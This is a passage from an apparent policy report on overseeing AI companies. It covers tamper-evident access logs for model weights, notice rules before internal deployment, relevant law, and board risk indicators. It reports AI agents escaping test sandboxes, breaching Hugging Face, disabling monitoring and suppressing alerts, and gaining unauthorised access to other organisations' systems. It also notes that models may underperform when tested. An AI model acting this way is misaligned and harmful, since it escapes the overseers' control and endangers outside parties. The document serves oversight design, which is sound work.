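These proofs can't expose tampering by the company if it keeps the only copy of the root. It could change entry 3, recalculate h3, h34, h1234 and the root, and present a consistent log with a false history. Even with a billion entries, it would have to recalculate only 31 hashes, which takes a fraction of a second. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes a log for AI agents, describes this weakness in CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service for cloud customers. CloudTrail can reveal altered records, but only if one trusts Amazon as its operator, so it doesn't help in a dispute with Amazon.

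The company should therefore send each new root to someone outside. This poses almost no risk to its secrets, because a root is 32 bytes long and nobody can reconstruct the entries from it. Even hourly roots would come to only 768 bytes a day. The interval matters because the company can still rewrite anything it has logged since it last sent a root. If it sends roots weekly, someone who copies the weights on Tuesday might have until Sunday to remove the entry.

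A dishonest company could also keep two logs, one for its directors and one for its assessor. Each log would grow normally, so each reader's checks would succeed. The readers would discover that they had seen different histories only if they compared roots.

Witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness is an outside party that signs a root only after checking that it extends the last root the witness signed. Suppose an AI company has three witnesses, such as a regulator, an assessor and a university, and overseers accept a root only if two of them have signed it. Two conflicting versions of the log would need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, recommends this kind of quorum.

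Witnesses don't read the log entries, so they don't need clearance, but they also can't tell whether an access was improper. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small devices that volunteers around the world run as witnesses for public logs.

A company could also hide recent entries by showing an old root that its witnesses had signed. Valsorda's first version of a similar log, described in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, did not check for this. He fixed it by checking the time on the witnesses' signatures.

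### Certificate Transparency

The best-known logs of this kind protect web browsing. A website presents the browser with a certificate, a file signed by a certificate authority to show that the browser has reached the real site. Browsers normally accept a certificate for any site from any authority they trust, so one careless or hacked authority can endanger every site. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates.

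That attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that use Merkle trees. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed evidence that at least two logs have accepted it. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

In September 2015, a certificate authority owned by Symantec issued a preliminary certificate for google.com without Google's permission, apparently during an internal test. Google found it in the logs within four days (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*).

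Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the site owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more in a few minutes, using only the public logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered, so its first investigation had found less than 1% of the total. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016. Chrome had previously required logging only for one premium type.

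Symantec may well have been honest but unable to measure its own problem. An AI company could likewise misreport how many people have opened its weights without meaning to, and an overseer with the log could discover the error.

A log doesn't help if nobody looks at it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that helps millions of devices find websites. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits that it missed them, although it runs both a public log and a service that alerts customers to such certificates. Its alerts didn't work for numerical addresses. It also received too many alerts to review by hand and hadn't filtered them well enough, so it hadn't turned them on for all its domains. Outsiders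 noticed the certificates first, and Zhang alerted a public mailing list in *Incident Report* (2025).

Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky. Most software that uses this type of certificate doesn't require logging, so Fina could have left the twelve certificates out of the logs.

Sigsum, a project that develops similar logs, suggests using them to detect unexpected commands on a server, which is close to what an AI company needs. But an AI company's log would be secret, so no outsider could do what Zhang did. A director also wouldn't know which engineers should have opened the weights last month, whereas Google knew which certificates it had requested. The log therefore has to include approvals, so that the director can compare them with the recorded access.

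### What the log can't prove

A Merkle tree shows that a log entry hasn't changed since it was written, but not that it was true. For example, an engineer could copy the weights for a buyer and log the copy as a backup. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes the checks that a log is working correctly from the check of its entries for evidence of wrongdoing. It warns that people often do only some of these checks and wrongly assume they have verified the log.

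The log also can't prove that the company recorded every access. If an administrator copies the weights directly from a disk without creating a log entry, every proof still succeeds. AI agents that can reach the logging software might alter or leave out records.

### One gate for every access

Companies can make unrecorded access much harder by forcing all access through one gate. Browsers do something similar when they refuse certificates that lack evidence of logging. Laurie and colleagues expect this refusal to give authorities a strong motive to log everything. For model weights, a gate could work like this:

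1. The company stores the weights only in encrypted form, and a single service, the gate, holds the keys.
2. A person or program that needs the weights asks the gate, which looks for a valid approval in the log.
3. The gate writes an entry for the access and waits for the log to confirm that it has saved the entry.
4. The gate then releases the key to the approved machine, and the network equipment counts the bytes that move.

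The gate has to wait in step 3 because if it released the key first and then crashed, the access might leave no record. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) is mainly about when software can safely treat a recorded decision as saved.

A thief could still use a copy made before the gate existed, or read the weights from the memory of a machine that had loaded them legitimately. Overseers can look for such gaps by asking a tester to try to load the weights without creating a log entry, searching the company's disks for unencrypted copies, and comparing the log's byte counts with figures from network equipment that another team runs.

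If the gate fails, nobody can load the model, so the company will want an emergency bypass. Staff in a hurry will be tempted to use it. Two people should have to open the bypass together, and opening it should immediately alert someone outside the project.

### Fixed queries for directors

A director could pick entries at random and ask about each one, but this rarely catches rare events. Suppose 50 of 100,000 accesses in a quarter were improper and the director checks a random 200. The chance that the sample contains at least one improper access is:

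1 − (1 − 50/100,000)^200 ≈ 0.095

That is about 10%. For a 95% chance, the director would have to check nearly 6,000 entries and also recognise the improper one.

It is better for the board to agree on fixed queries and run them every quarter. They could include:

- Which accesses had no approval, or one that came afterwards?
- Did anyone approve their own request?
- Who moved more than 1% of a model's size in total over the quarter?
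- Who opened the assets of a project they didn't belong to?
- Which accounts stayed active after their owners had left or changed teams?
- How often did someone use the emergency bypass?

If all 50 improper accesses lacked an approval, the first query would find them all. Directors would receive the number of matches for each query and an explanation of each match. Most explanations will be innocent, and if there are hundreds every quarter, the directors will stop reading them, much as Cloudflare's staff could not keep up with their alerts. A technical adviser could help the directors narrow the queries. A small random sample is still useful for finding misconduct that no query covers.

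Directors also need to know that the answer to a query is complete. Crosby and Wallach solved this by attaching extra information to the tree. In the example with eight entries, each point in the tree could carry a count of the unapproved accesses below it, and the software would include that count in the hash. If entries 3 and 7 lacked approval, the root would carry a count of two, and a company that showed the directors only entry 3 could not account for the other. But the company has to choose what to count when it writes the entries, so the board should settle its main queries before the log starts.

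The same method lets a company delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted only those. That would help it comply with privacy laws that limit how long an employer may keep staff records.

### The log as a target

The log shows who opens each asset, when they usually do so, and through which software, so a spy who stole it would learn whom to bribe and which machines to attack. The witnesses need only the root hashes, so the company can keep the entries inside, encrypted and readable by very few people.

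Replacing employees' names with hashes would give them only weak protection. If a company has 5,000 employees, a thief can hash all their names in an instant and see which ones match. Valsorda had this problem with email addresses in his log, which lets people look up one another's encryption keys. He replaced each address with a code that only the holder of a private key can calculate but anyone can verify. An AI company could use such codes for its staff. An assessor investigating one engineer would get that engineer's code and could find the engineer's entries without learning who else was in the log.

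Replacing people's names with codes in the log doesn't hide their patterns of access. If the log shows that the person behind one code opens the company's strongest model at 2 a.m. every night, a spy who has the log and knows who works late can probably guess who that person is.

Managers can misuse the log too. A manager trying to identify a whistleblower could search for everyone who opened an incident report in the week before a newspaper wrote about the incident. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers, and recommend making access to the logs auditable. The company could also deny project leaders access to the log and require a written reason for any search by name.

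### AI audit trails in 2026

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that covers a language model's whole lifecycle, from training data to incident response. They have built a small part of it as a free Python library. The library records events in fine-tuning, evaluation and use, lets managers enter approvals and waivers, and links all the entries in a hash chain. They also describe outside timestamps and a ledger run by a neutral party, but the library relies on the hash chain alone. Anyone who controlled its log file could therefore rewrite the whole chain without detection, unless an outsider had kept a recent hash. They have not tested whether an audit trail changes anyone's behaviour, which they leave to future experiments.

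Several other projects record what AI agents do. *Right to History* (2026) applies Merkle-tree logs to agents' actions on a computer's operating system, and claims to be the first to do so. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* built and measured software that saves a receipt for each decision under a company's AI policy. The software has no witnesses, so nothing in it stops its operator from showing different histories to different readers.

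Two projects from September 2026 involve outsiders. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of an agent's whole session, adds a trusted timestamp and enters it in a Merkle-tree log. A timestamp proves that a record existed at a certain time, but a company could obtain timestamps for two conflicting records. *Agent Flight Recorder* anchors its records on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold. This makes conflicting versions easier to spot if readers know where on the blockchain to look.

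These projects focus on how AI systems behave, so an AI company would have to adapt them to record who opens its weights. The logging software would probably be the easy part, since Valsorda added a Merkle-tree log to his service by changing about 250 lines of code. Routing every use of the weights through one access point would take much longer, because training, testing and serving customers each load them differently.

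## Notice before a model is used inside the company

An access log shows who is using a model only after they have started. Under a notice rule, the company in the hypothetical restricted project would have had to tell the safety team before its engineers started using the model.

A model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, compares this to a new aircraft that crashes during a test flight and hits people on the ground.

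### What counts as internal deployment

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, whether or not the company ever releases it. A notice rule needs a more exact definition, because "use" could cover almost anything that happens to a model after training starts. Under one workable test, a model is deployed internally if anyone relies on its output for a purpose other than training or measuring that model, or lets the model act on systems outside its test environment.

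A model that runs only in tests is not deployed by this definition. Its answers are used only for scoring, and staff discard the code it writes. If an engineer copies some of that code into the company's software, the company has deployed the model. Many people use the term more loosely. Transformer treats the July breach of Hugging Face as a case of an internally deployed model going rogue, although the agents were being tested.

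A model that writes code for its successor is deployed, even if no employee queries it. Transformer points out that such a model could falsify numbers or hide unfavorable results in the experiments that shape the next one. A model that grades its successor's answers or writes its training problems should also count as deployed. OpenAI's policy statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is less clear. It defines internal deployment as employees using models for practical work, but the earlier stage it calls research also includes using models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to contain them. A model that wrote training problems in a sandbox might therefore influence its successor without leaving the research stage.

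A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training. If three engineers use one to repair the company's software, they have deployed it. The number of users is a poor guide to risk, since one engineer can start hundreds of copies. But requiring a notice whenever three people try out a checkpoint for an afternoon would be excessive. The rule could exempt trials of up to two days if the model can only answer questions and nobody keeps what it produces.

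### Notice, waiting periods and approval

With plain notice, the company tells its overseers about a new use and can begin at once. With a waiting period, it must wait a fixed number of days and can then begin if nobody objects. With approval, it can't begin until an overseer agrees. A slow overseer therefore causes no delay under plain notice, a known delay under a waiting period, and possibly months of delay under approval.

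In June 2026 the US government came close to requiring its approval for the release of GPT-5.6. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI agreed but said this shouldn't become the long-term default. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that President Trump had ordered a voluntary framework the same month, under which companies would offer the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Both measures concern release, so neither would have covered the restricted project.

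Waiting periods are common in older industries. A company that wants to begin testing a new drug on people in the United States sends an application to the Food and Drug Administration and waits 30 days. It can then start unless the agency has imposed a "clinical hold". The company must also send later changes to the trial plan to the agency and an ethics board, but these don't start another 30-day wait. A change that removes an immediate danger to patients can take effect before the company notifies the agency.

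Companies planning a large merger also notify the government and wait 30 days, or 15 if the buyer offers to buy shares directly from shareholders for cash. If the government asks for more information, the wait normally lasts until 30 days after the companies supply it. Merging early can bring fines of more than $50,000 a day.

Nuclear plants make changes too often to wait for approval each time, so a federal rule sets out which changes need it. The operator needs prior approval if a change would alter the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria, which include more than a minimal increase in the expected frequency of an accident and the possibility of a new type of accident. For other changes covered by the rule, the operator can go ahead without approval, but must record its reasons and send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a summary at least every 24 months.

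### A notice rule for an AI company

An AI company could combine these ideas by requiring a short wait before a model is first used and before it is allowed to do anything more. Routine updates would need only a log entry.

| Part | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The company is about to use a model for the first time or give it wider permissions |
| Recipients | The safety team, one named director, and any embedded assessor or regulator entitled to notice |
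| Content | One page with the model's codename, uses, permissions, finished and overdue tests, open incidents, and a person to ask |
| Clock | Five working days from a complete notice; a recipient with a specific concern can add ten |
| Exceptions | Short trials, and urgent security repairs if two executives sign and send the notice within 24 hours |
| Penalty | The access software keeps the model switched off; anyone who bypasses it loses the power to approve deployments |

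The five days should start only when the notice is complete. Otherwise, a project's leader could send an almost empty page and let the time pass while the safety team asked for the rest. In the restricted project, a complete notice would have listed the altered grading program as an incident and the sabotage test as overdue. The notice doesn't need to describe training methods, so OpenAI's embedded assessors, who can already receive checkpoints according to ITPro, would learn little from it that could help a rival.

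A waiting period is useful only if somebody reads the notice during it. If the safety team receives twenty notices a week, it will let most of them through unread, so the trigger for sending one has to be selective.

### A run with 40 checkpoints

Suppose a company trains a model for 20 weeks and saves two checkpoints a week. The run uses 2 × 10^26 calculations, spread evenly, so each checkpoint has had 5 × 10^24 more than the one before. California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

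10^26 ÷ (5 × 10^24) = 20

Checkpoint 21 is therefore the first above that line. Meanwhile, this happens:

- At checkpoint 12, three engineers begin using the model to edit the company's code.
- At checkpoint 18, the security team runs 700 copies in a hacking test.
- At checkpoint 25, a routine test finds that the model has crossed the company's danger threshold for hacking.
- At checkpoint 26, the company lets the model run programs unattended on its research cluster.
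- At checkpoint 34, all engineers get access and start thousands of copies.

Four possible triggers would produce different notices:

| Trigger | Checkpoints with a notice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 calculations | 21 | Comes more than a month after the engineers began |
| Danger threshold crossed | 25 | The company tests only every fifth checkpoint, so the model may have crossed up to four checkpoints earlier |
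| New permissions | 12, 26, 34 | Misses the hacking test, which gave the model no access to outside systems |
| More than 500 copies at once | 18, 34 | Misses the three engineers and the unattended programs |

Compute is the easiest of these to measure, but it doesn't indicate what a model can access, and any fixed limit becomes outdated as training methods improve. Measured capability tracks the danger more closely, though a model that detects a test might score below its true ability. Permissions make the best main trigger because the company grants them itself and its software can block them until a notice is given. A count of copies is a useful backstop. Together these two triggers would produce four notices, at checkpoints 12, 18, 26 and 34.

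Capability is better used to decide how strict the rule should be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required safeguards during development once a model reached the "Critical" danger level, whether or not the company planned to deploy it. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 but still tied controls to capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI more closely monitored training and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI decided on 7 August that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in hacking, it extended the monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. In the example, the company could likewise require approval instead of a wait at checkpoints 26 and 34, which came after the model had crossed the threshold.

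### What the law requires

California and New York both regulate internal use, but neither state requires notice before it begins.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it keeps for itself. But developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

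These developers must also publish how they review risks when they decide to use a model "extensively" inside the company. The law doesn't define "extensively", and use by three engineers probably wouldn't count.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains almost the same duty to send summaries, except that a state office must agree to any other schedule. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that under current guidance, summaries are due 30 days after each quarter ends. If staff start using a model on 2 January, the state might not hear of it until 30 April, 118 days later. Both laws require only summaries of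 assessments, so a company that hasn't assessed a model has nothing to send.

Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if lives are in immediate danger. But the definition is narrow. The breach of Hugging Face didn't kill or injure anyone, so it would probably qualify only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Even that wouldn't count if the evaluation had been designed to provoke such deception.

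California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company required to report. New York can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both states exempt the internal-use summaries from public-records requests, and California must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. A state office could therefore receive advance notices under similar protection.

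The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 training calculations. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, signatories also send a report on the model's risks before they put it on the European market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company manages risk under the Code. Through these two duties, European officials may learn early that a model exists, but not when staff begin to use it. The Act's preamble also says the duties shouldn't apply when a model is used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of a product's code might be essential to that product, though a company could dispute this.

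The FRONTIER Act, proposed in the US Congress, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main duties, which include audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, but not notice before internal use. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that the bill was with a House committee and that its sponsor hoped for a November hearing. The bill would also bring the state frontier laws under federal control, so New York's quarterly filings might soon end.

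### The July and September incidents

The breach of Hugging Face began in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking abilities fully. The agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and entered Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

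A notice before internal deployment would not have covered the attack, because the agents were taking a test. A trigger based on permissions would also have missed it, because nobody had given the agents permission to reach the internet. The limit of 500 copies would have led to a notice, since about 700 agents took part.

On 20 September, a model still in training exploited an error in the settings of DNS, which translates website names into addresses, and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家. Nobody was using this model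 for work, so a deployment notice would not have covered it either.

The rule therefore needs another trigger for risky training and evaluations. It could cover any model that is above a set capability level and can run programs, if the company has reduced the model's safeguards, is training it by reinforcement learning, or plans to run more than 500 copies. The notice would describe how the environment is isolated and who last tried to break out of it.

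Such a notice might not have prevented either incident. In September the company could have told an overseer, honestly but wrongly, that the model had no route to the internet. The overseer's best chance of preventing the escape would have been to ask for a break-out test before training began. Once a model has escaped, overseers depend on monitoring. OpenAI replayed the July records through its newer monitoring system and found that it would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it already understood. September's alert is stronger evidence because the system raised it during a real escape.

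OpenAI has since written rules for both training and deployment. Its guidelines of 29 September cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The November statement requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and again before release. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" look at these decisions, so a director might not hear of each one. A one-page notice at every review would take little extra work.

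### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about safety, and created a public nuisance. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office said the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment.

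IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were attacks. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so the court orders Bonta seeks probably matter more. They would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

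OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on the state's claims when it filed them.

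Bonta cites a case that a deployment notice would have covered. In October, OpenAI reported that agents already working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A notice would at least have given overseers a chance to ask whether the agents could access the monitoring system.

Notices would also leave a record of what a company knew before an accident. That record would help a court decide whether the accident was foreseeable, but it would give the company's lawyers a reason to keep each notice vague. Fixed fields, such as the date of the last break-out test, would make vagueness harder.

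### What a thief could learn from a notice

A security officer may object that a notice shows thieves which model to steal and when it becomes useful. A codename and a date reveal less than a full safety assessment, but a list of overdue tests and open incidents would help an attacker find weak points.

The company could send outside recipients a shorter notice with only a number, a date, a broad class of permissions, a contact and a hash. It would calculate the hash from a safety file that stays inside the company and contains the test results, incidents and reasons for the decision. With this method, called a hash commitment, the company can't secretly rewrite the file after an accident, because an overseer who later opens it can check its hash against the one in the notice.

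As with hashed employee names, a thief could hash every possible version of a simple form and look for a match. A form with 20 yes-or-no questions has only 2^20 possible versions, or about a million. The company can prevent this by adding 32 random bytes to the file before hashing it, which multiplies the number of possibilities by 2^256. It stores those bytes with the file and later reveals them together.

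A dishonest company could prepare two files, one reassuring and one alarming, submit a hash of each, and later open whichever suited it. Numbering the notices and allowing one hash per number prevents this. The company could also claim to have lost the file, so failing to produce it should carry the same penalty as sending no notice. The rule should specify when the company must open the file, perhaps after six months or immediately after a serious incident.

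The commitment doesn't prove that the file is accurate, and people who can't read the file can't object to the dangers it describes. At least one cleared person, such as the safety liaison or the named director, therefore has to read the whole file during the waiting period. Outsiders who hold only the hash can later find out what that person knew.

### Models that change every week

The other objection is that waiting slows a company down too much when it has a new model every few days. If each of the 40 checkpoints needed five working days' notice, two newer ones would exist by the time staff could use it, and the company would always be working with an outdated version.

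The drug and nuclear rules suggest a way around this. One notice could cover all later checkpoints from the same run, as long as their permissions stay the same and routine tests show no new danger. In the example, the company would wait at checkpoints 12, 26 and 34, for about three weeks in total. Training would continue throughout, and after the first wait the engineers could keep using the model with its existing permissions.

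A three-week delay would still hurt a company that is racing its rivals, especially if they don't have to wait. But OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and lost another 11 days in September. Those pauses stopped training itself, and OpenAI couldn't plan for them. A few waits for new permissions would probably be much less disruptive, though there is no guarantee that they would have prevented the pauses.

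The greater risk is that a company wrongly decides a new checkpoint is no more dangerous than the last. Nuclear operators make a similar judgement about their own changes under the nuclear rule, and California's San Onofre plant replaced its steam generators largely without prior approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of them leaked after less than a year of use, inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes, and the plant never ran again. An AI company could have its safety team recheck a few randomly chosen updates each month. If the team found one that the project had misjudged, the whole run would need a new notice.

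## Standard risk reports and leading indicators for boards

A notice describes one model on one day, so a director could read every notice for a year and still not know whether the company's safeguards were getting better or worse. The board needs the same measurements at regular intervals to see the trend.

A standard risk report covers the same questions every time, uses the same measures, and arrives on fixed dates, whether or not anything has happened. Its writers must also explain any large change, including a change in how they measure something. The two-page report on the hypothetical restricted project followed none of these rules. If it had included a required line for overdue safety tests, the leader would have had to either report the three overdue tests or lie about them.

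### Injury rates at the Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. It escaped through a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. A panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe from such accidents. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strained backs. They are a poor measure of process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks.

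The US Chemical Safety Board found that most of the tower's start-ups in the previous five years had also produced abnormally high liquid levels or pressures, and that BP had not investigated them as near misses. A count of those start-ups would have been a leading indicator, a measurement that tends to worsen before harm occurs. It would have given better warning than deaths and injuries, which are lagging indicators because they change only after the harm.

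In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard with four tiers of process safety measures. The first tier counts larger leaks and the second counts smaller ones. The third counts challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve opening, and the fourth tracks lapses in everyday discipline, such as overdue inspections. Events in the third and fourth tiers are more common than leaks, so managers can see a trend before anyone gets hurt. For an AI company, an agent's blocked attempt to switch off its monitor would belong in the third tier and a skipped safety test in the fourth.

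### Green, white, yellow and red

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has published colour-coded performance indicators for reactors since 2000, using figures that plants report every quarter. One indicator is the number of unplanned scrams, or sudden reactor shutdowns, per 7,000 hours of operation. Up to three is green, more than three is white, more than six is yellow and more than 25 is red. The agency also publishes a table showing how it will respond as results worsen, from extra inspections to an order to shut down.

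Because the bands and responses are fixed in advance, a nuclear plant's managers can't decide after a bad quarter that five scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) are acceptable. An AI company's board could also set limits and responses in advance, for example by agreeing that no model gets wider permissions while the company monitors less than 95% of its agents' activity.

Colours can also hide a trend. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, coolant leakage rose while acid was eating through the reactor's lid, but the leakage stayed well below the legal limit. A board should therefore see the number and its history beside the colour.

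### A one-page board report

This is roughly what a quarterly page could look like for a hypothetical company:

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | What it warns of | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the danger threshold for hacking | 6 of 10 threshold tasks solved | 8 of 10 | The model may cross before safeguards are ready | Test the model half-heartedly, or move the threshold |
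| Safety tests skipped or shortened | 1 of 40 | 6 of 44 | Deadlines are overriding checks | Take a test off the required list |
| Open exceptions to security rules | 12, the oldest 30 days | 19, the oldest 140 days | Temporary gaps are becoming permanent | Loosen the rule so that nobody needs an exception |
| Agent activity monitored | 97% | 99% | Agents are working where nobody looks | Leave unmonitored systems out of the total |
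| Incidents and near misses | 3 and 41 | 2 and 17 | Safeguards are failing, or staff have stopped reporting | Call them ordinary bugs |
| Median time to fix an incident | 9 days | 21 days | Repairs are falling behind | Close cases early and open new ones |
| Formal dissents | 4 | 0 | Staff see dangers, or no longer dare to mention them | Settle objections in conversation |

This page could mislead a hurried director because it shows better monitoring, fewer incidents and no dissents, but not how many runs the company's agents did. A run is one task from start to finish. If the agents did one million runs last quarter and five million this quarter, unmonitored runs would have risen from 30,000 to 50,000, even though their share fell. Near misses would have dropped from 41 per million runs to 3.4, which is hard to believe in a quarter when staff skipped more tests. Together with the lack of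 dissents, that drop suggests that people have stopped reporting problems. The director should ask for the number of runs and for a few private conversations with staff.

The first row works only if the company has defined a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve AI companies. Nine had capability thresholds, and only seven planned to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it. A company that doesn't do this may think its model is further from a threshold than it is. The EU's Code of Practice requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, so signatories should always have a next threshold to measure against.

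Thresholds also change. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such updates may be justified, but a board should see results against both the old and the new threshold for at least two reports. Otherwise it can't tell whether a change in results comes from the model or from the threshold.

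Directors need to know what activity a monitoring percentage leaves out. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and a monitor checked all their actions before they took effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 that month. A second system reviewed the records afterwards, and about 50 urgent cases a week went to human reviewers. These figures are useful but cover only one platform. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources among the August report's topics.

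The biological filters had a similar gap. The Next Web reported that Anthropic left them off for eleven months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and it downgraded that verdict after discovering the gap. A figure for the filters' coverage, even one calculated in good faith, would not have revealed the problem if the people calculating it had forgotten the contractors. The total used to measure coverage should come from a list of every place where a model runs, such as the list behind a live dashboard.

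Reports should measure the time to fix an incident from when the failure began. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It noted that the earliest had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Measuring from discovery would have left out the months before detection and made a quick repair look like a success.

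Some indicators can make people behave less safely. The nuclear indicator counts shutdowns that operators start by hand, and industry representatives objected that this might make an operator hesitate to shut down a reactor in an emergency. An AI company should avoid counting a halted training run as a failure, or engineers may wait too long to halt one.

### Reading "none found"

Suppose the company reviews 1,000 randomly chosen agent runs and reports no violations of its safety rules. The calculation used for Apollo's 3,000 transcripts gives the highest rate of violations, *p*, still compatible with that result at 95% confidence:

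(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 violations in a million runs. A director can get nearly the same answer by dividing three by the number of runs reviewed. To rule out a rate above ten in a million, the company would have to review about 300,000 runs and find no violations.

If the reviewers had found one violation, the limit would have risen only to about 0.47%, so finding none instead of one is weak evidence that things are going well. A single severe violation may still matter a great deal in itself.

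The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they see. If they catch only half of the violations planted as a test, the limit doubles to 6,000 in a million. Two quarters in which reviewers find no violations would halve the limit, but only if the models and their permissions stayed the same, which is unlikely in a company that keeps training new models.

So "none found" should always come with the sample's size and source, and the number of planted violations the reviewers caught. For the company above, the line might read: "None found in 1,000 runs drawn at random from all five million. Reviewers caught 18 of 20 planted violations. The true number could be as high as about 17,000." This is much less reassuring than "no violations", but it gives the board a better basis for deciding whether to pay for more reviewers.

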